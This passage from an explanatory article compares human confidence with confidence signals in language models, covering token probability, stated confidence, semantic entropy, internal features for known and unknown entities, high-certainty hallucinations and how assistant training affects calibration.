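| Low | 61% | 51% |
| Medium | 81% | 86% |
| High | 87% | 77% |

People corrected their confident errors most often, a pattern psychologists call the hypercorrection effect. But the old answer still came to mind in about three quarters of cases. These figures come from only the 23 people who had made errors at every level of confidence.

Surprise is one explanation. In their 2006 experiments, Butterfield and Metcalfe had students listen for tones while reading the corrections. The students missed more tones when the correction concerned a confident error, and they later did better on the questions for which they had missed a tone. The surprising corrections apparently took more of their attention. Familiarity also contributes, since people more often already knew of the right answer when their error had been confident. Butler, Fazio and Marsh report in *The hypercorrection effect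 persists over a week, but high-confidence errors return* that the benefit lasts at least a week, although some confident errors come back.

A user's correction to a language model is usually lost when the conversation ends, and it may fail even during the conversation. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025) uses "delusion" for a hallucination that a model gives with an unusually high belief score, and reports that such errors persist despite counterevidence. This looks like the opposite of hypercorrection, although the people in the 2001 experiment knew that the feedback was correct, whereas a model has to weigh a user's claim against what it learned in training.

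Training on the correction is a closer parallel, and a confident error does get a stronger push there. A model computes a score for each possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. A training step on the right answer gives that answer's score an upward push of 1 − P(right answer) and each wrong answer's score a downward push of P(that answer). If a model gives "Truro" a probability of 0.9 and the right answer, "Leeds", 0.05, the push is 0.95 upward on "Leeds" and 0.9 downward on "Truro". If it gives "Truro" 0.3 and "Leeds" 0.2, the pushes are 0.8 and 0.3. But the scores also have to change more to correct a confident error, so the stronger push doesn't guarantee that the model will correct it sooner.

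### Token probability and stated confidence

The most direct signal is the probability a model gives to the tokens of its answer. For an answer s to a question x, the software multiplies the probabilities of the successive tokens:

P(s | x) = Π P(sᵢ | s₁ … sᵢ₋₁, x)

If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the whole answer has a probability of 0.36, their product. Multiplying makes longer answers less probable, so researchers often average the logarithms of the token probabilities instead. Others use only the first token of the actual answer, because later tokens tend to be highly probable whether or not the answer is right. Once a model answering "Truro" has written "Tru", for example, "ro" is nearly certain.

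Token probability measures how likely a particular wording is, so each wording of a claim can have a low probability simply because the claim can be worded in many ways. A token's probability also depends on the text before it. If the model has already written that a novelist was Cornish, "Truro" becomes much more probable, even if "Cornish" was a mistake.

Stated confidence is a model's reply when asked how sure it is, such as "fairly sure" or 80%. The model generates this reply token by token, as it does any other text, so the number need not match the probability of the answer. Training can bring the two closer, but *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) cites studies that found such self-reports often unreliable.

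A method called P(True) combines the two signals. Researchers show the model several of its own answers, ask whether a particular one is true, and use the probability of the reply "true" as the confidence score. The model does not have to name a number, but the score still depends on how the question is worded.

### Agreement among samples and internal activations

A model's repeated answers can show how much its response depends on chance. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure this by asking the same question several times and sorting the answers by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. "Truro" and "She was born in Truro" therefore count as one answer. The semantic entropy is then

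SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) log P(c | x)

where the sum runs over the groups c, and P(c | x) is the probability that an answer to question x falls into group c. Researchers can estimate P(c | x) from the token probabilities or, more simply, from the share of sampled answers in each group.

Suppose that a model gives ten answers to the question about the novelist, of which six mean Truro, three mean Leeds and one means Penzance. With natural logarithms,

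SE = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same thing, and ln 10, or about 2.30, if they named ten different towns.

The sorting is a weak point. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about when a broadcaster launched its digital service. Some answers gave only the year 1998 and others gave 1 October 1998, and the method treated these as different meanings and wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Li and Du, 2026) points out that the groups can also depend on the order in which the software compares the answers. Li and Du let an answer belong partly to several groups, and report more stable estimates when there are few samples.

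Finally, researchers can train a classifier to predict from a model's internal activations whether its answer will be right. Training requires a set of questions with known answers, and the classifier may learn a pattern that correlates with accuracy only on those questions. For instance, activations carry traces of how recently a model trained on a name, which could predict accuracy on one set of questions but not on another.

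Farquhar and colleagues compared versions of these signals on five sets of questions and six models, without giving the models any documents. They measured each signal by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

| Basis of the confidence score | AUROC |
|---|---|
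| Token probabilities of the sampled answers, ignoring meaning | 0.691 |
| Probability of judging its own answer true | 0.698 |
| Classifier trained on internal activations | 0.687 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |

Agreement in meaning was clearly the best of these signals, but it still ranked about one pair in five in the wrong order. The classifier became less accurate on a different kind of question. The models date from 2023, and the true-or-false method improved with model size, so the gap may be smaller in current models.

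Semantic entropy can't detect an error that a model makes every time, and it often misses one that the model makes almost every time. If a model wrongly answers "Truro" in 95% of conversations, about 60% of tests that sample ten answers will get "Truro" all ten times and measure an entropy of 0. Human confidence has the same weakness on Koriat's misleading questions, where nearly everyone is drawn to the same wrong answer.

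### Four readings of one answer

Suppose an assistant writes, "Like the people in her books, she was Cornish, and she was born in Truro." The four signals might have the following values, which are invented for this example.

| Signal | Reading | Apparent meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Truro" after the preceding words | 0.95 | Almost certain |
| Stated confidence | 80% | Fairly sure |
| Ten answers from new conversations | Six Truro, three Leeds, one Penzance | Unsure |
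| Classifier trained on activations | 30% chance of being right | Probably wrong |

These readings are compatible because they measure different things. "Truro" is a likely continuation once "Cornish" is in the sentence. The repeated answers start from the question, before the model has written "Cornish". The classifier's 30% means that 30% of the answers with similar activations in its training data were right, and the stated 80% is what the model produces when asked for a number.

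Token probability and semantic entropy also conflict in practice. Simhi and colleagues asked a Llama model who wrote the song "The Climb". The reference answer was Alexander, but the model answered Miley Cyrus, who sang it. The first token of that answer had a probability of only 0.42, yet the semantic entropy was almost 0. The model may have divided the probability among different ways of beginning the same wrong answer.

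### Why an assertive tone is no evidence

The sentence "She was born in Truro" sounds equally certain whether the model gave "Truro" a probability of 0.95 or 0.3, so readers can't tell from the text how likely the alternatives were. Encyclopedias and obituaries state birthplaces flatly, and a model that has learned to write like them does the same. Post-training can make the style more polished without adding facts.

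Tone is useful evidence only if it differs between right and wrong answers. If a model states 95% of its right answers and 95% of its wrong ones without hedging, the lack of a hedge should not change a reader's estimate of whether an answer is right. If developers train the model to hedge half of its wrong answers and only a tenth of its right ones, an unhedged answer is 1.8 times as likely when the model is right (0.9 against 0.5), and a hedged answer is five times as likely when it is wrong. To draw either conclusion, the reader has to know how often a particular model hedges its right and wrong answers.

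People also sound surer than they are, especially when they want to persuade someone. But a speaker who is struggling to remember often pauses or changes their mind mid-sentence, without being trained to. A language model takes about as long to write "Truro" when the answer is a guess as when it is well established.

### Familiar names and missing facts

Models have internal signals that distinguish subjects they have learned about from those they haven't. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found these signals in two Gemma 2 models using a sparse autoencoder, which represents a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a subject as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

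Across all four types, some features were active almost only for known subjects and others almost only for unknown ones. One "known" feature responded to Michael Jordan and *12 Angry Men*, while an "unknown" feature responded to the misspelled "Michael Joordan" and the nonexistent film *20 Angry Men*.

To test whether these features affect the answer, the researchers changed their strength in the chat versions of the models. When they strengthened the "unknown" feature, the smaller model declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown subjects, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Removing that feature's direction from the weights made refusals much rarer. When they strengthened the "known" feature, the model invented facts about a made-up player, Wilson Brown. They had found the features in versions of the models from before post-training, so post-training seems to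 have connected an existing signal to the reply "I don't know".

The features also affected how the model retrieves facts. The "unknown" feature reduced attention from later parts of the model to the name, and retrieving facts about the name depends on that attention. The interventions were strong, about twice the size of the activations they changed, and their effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model. These results show that the features can control refusal, but not how much they contribute to it in ordinary use.

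The same model's answers can fail to reflect this signal. When Ferrando and colleagues asked questions such as "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown?", the model favoured "yes" even for unknown subjects. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made "yes" less likely for known subjects. The internal signal therefore affects the model's answers about its knowledge, but it doesn't overcome the general tendency to answer "yes".

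Recognising a subject is different from knowing a particular fact about it. In Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for declining to answer seem to be active by default in conversations with a user, and features for familiar names suppress them. When asked for a paper by the researcher Josh Batson, the model replied that it couldn't confidently name one. When asked for a paper by the much better-known Andrej Karpathy, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. Features for known subjects were weakly active in the Karpathy case, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline. This is a single example, and the features probably explain only part of the behaviour.

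People make a similar mistake when familiarity with a topic makes them confident of a particular answer. Familiarity is a reasonable basis for confidence, because people and models are generally more accurate on subjects they have encountered often. It is unreliable when the subject is familiar but the fact is obscure, such as the title of a famous scientist's dissertation. A model might therefore decline to say where an obscure novelist was born but invent a birthplace for a famous novelist's sister.

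Familiarity plays a similar role in people and in Claude, but it appears to work differently. In people, it can make an answer feel right after it has come to mind, whereas in Claude it appears to remove an obstacle to answering, after which the model produces whatever is most plausible. A person can also notice that they know the name well and still can't think of the title. To do this, a model would need a signal about the particular fact. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature that might provide one in a small Gemma chat model. The feature is active in ordinary text about undisclosed or unknown information, and its strength before the model answered predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.732, which is well above chance but too weak to rely on for a single answer.

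### Hallucinations with high certainty

A model can give a wrong answer with high certainty on several measures at once, even when it is able to answer correctly. Simhi and colleagues searched for such cases in models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They first selected questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six. They then asked each question again after an irrelevant introduction, such as a child's request for help with a school project, and kept the answers that were now wrong. For each of these, they checked whether the model's certainty was above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

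Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were above the certainty threshold, depending on the model and the measure of certainty. This limits any method that withholds only uncertain answers. In tests, three such methods all let through a considerable share of the errors, and the one that counted distinct answers among the samples did worst.

Wrong answers with high token probability were rare. On one set of trivia questions, a Mistral model gave 691 wrong answers and 18,916 right ones after the child's introduction. About a fifth of the wrong answers were above the threshold for token probability, or roughly 140 answers (0.7% of the total). The researchers had first discarded doubtful cases, so the true share could be somewhat higher.

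Some of the remaining errors are debatable. When the question was who played the mother in *Lost in Space*, the researchers counted "Molly Parker" as a hallucination because the reference answer was June Lockhart. Both are correct, since Parker played the part in the later remake. For a question about the measure of the number of species in an area, "species richness" is a better answer than the reference, "biodiversity". A Mistral chat model made a clearer error when it gave a probability of 0.99 to "J.K. Rowling" as the publisher of a Harry Potter book. This resembles the errors of association in which a model names whoever is most strongly linked to the subject, regardless of the word "published".

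Simhi and colleagues argue that these errors aren't random, because many appeared with both introductions they tried. For the same Mistral model, the confident errors from the two versions overlapped by 28%, compared with about 5% for randomly chosen errors. But the least confident errors overlapped by 23%, so consistency isn't specific to confident errors, and the errors seem to depend mostly on the question.

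### What assistant training does to calibration

Post-training makes high-certainty errors more common. About a fifth of the Mistral base model's wrong answers had a token probability of at least 0.5, while in the version trained to follow instructions, about a fifth had at least 0.9. Simhi and colleagues found similar shifts in Llama and Gemma, and conclude that instruction-tuned models are less well calibrated. They note that OpenAI reported poorer calibration in GPT-4 after such training.

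Their figures don't quite establish this. A calibrated model should be wrong in 10% of the cases where its confidence is 0.9, so we should expect some confident errors. The instruction-tuned Mistral model gave 1,338 wrong answers and 16,512 right ones in this test. A fifth of the wrong answers, about 270, had a probability of 0.9 or more. If even half of the right answers did too, only about 3% of the answers at that level would be wrong. The test can't settle the question either way, because it includes only questions that the model had already answered correctly six times.

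Calibration is also different from the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. If training raised the probability of every answer from around 0.6 to around 0.9, the probabilities would no longer match the model's accuracy, but right answers could still score higher than wrong ones. A developer could then fix the calibration by checking how often answers at each level are right and adjusting the scores to match. This adjustment could not separate right answers from wrong ones if both received the same scores.

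One plausible reason for the shift is scoring that favours a guess over "I don't know". A model that concentrates its probability on one reply can do well under such scoring even if it is often wrong.

### Errors and abstentions in recent tests

A confidence signal reduces hallucination only if a low value triggers some action, such as the assistant replying "I don't know". Each such reply prevents an error if the answer would have been wrong, but loses a correct answer if it would have been right. Suppose one model answers all 100 questions on a test and gets 50 right, while another answers only 60 and gets 45 right. The first is more accurate over the whole test, but it makes 50 errors and the second makes 15. Accuracy alone doesn't show this difference, so test results need to include errors and abstentions separately.

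A model can also make fewer errors by stating less. In the 2026 *Beyond Questions* test, Llama 4 Scout left out most of the facts it could have stated, yet its claims were right only about as often as those of DeepSeek V3.2, which left out fewer. This suggests that Scout wasn't leaving out the claims most likely to be wrong.

Abstention also depends on the instructions. In the trivia tests by Kim and colleagues, the models rarely expressed doubt unless they were invited to say "I don't know."

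Withholding the least certain answers can improve the accuracy of the rest. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people and checked 150 of the claims. Removing the claims with the highest semantic entropy, which GPT-4 repeated least consistently, generally left a more accurate set than removing those it judged least likely to be true when asked. When they removed a fifth or more of the claims, a version of the second method did slightly better.

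### Which inferences from human confidence work for models

Listeners often trust an account more if it is detailed, and with people there is some reason to, because recollected detail can support accurate recognition. Detail doesn't justify the same trust in a model's answer, because the model generates details in the same way as the main claim, and each added detail is another chance to be wrong. If an answer contains three independent details that each have an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is only 51%.

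Inconsistency is a better guide than confidence to whether a person or a model knows the answer. A witness who names a different town each time probably doesn't know, and the same is true of a model that names a different town in each separate conversation.

People also learn how far to trust a particular colleague's "fairly sure". A developer can do this with a model by recording how often its answers at a given level of confidence are right. The record applies only to the same model, the same confidence signal and similar questions. A colleague's habits change slowly, but a developer can replace a model overnight, and the new model may be right more or less often when it uses the same words.

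Someone who trusts a Cornish historian about a famous novelist may reasonably extend some of that trust to the historian's answers about an obscure one, because the historian can usually tell when a question goes beyond what they have studied. A model that answers well about famous novelists may have a signal for unfamiliar names, but that signal offers little protection when the question asks for an obscure fact about a famous novelist.
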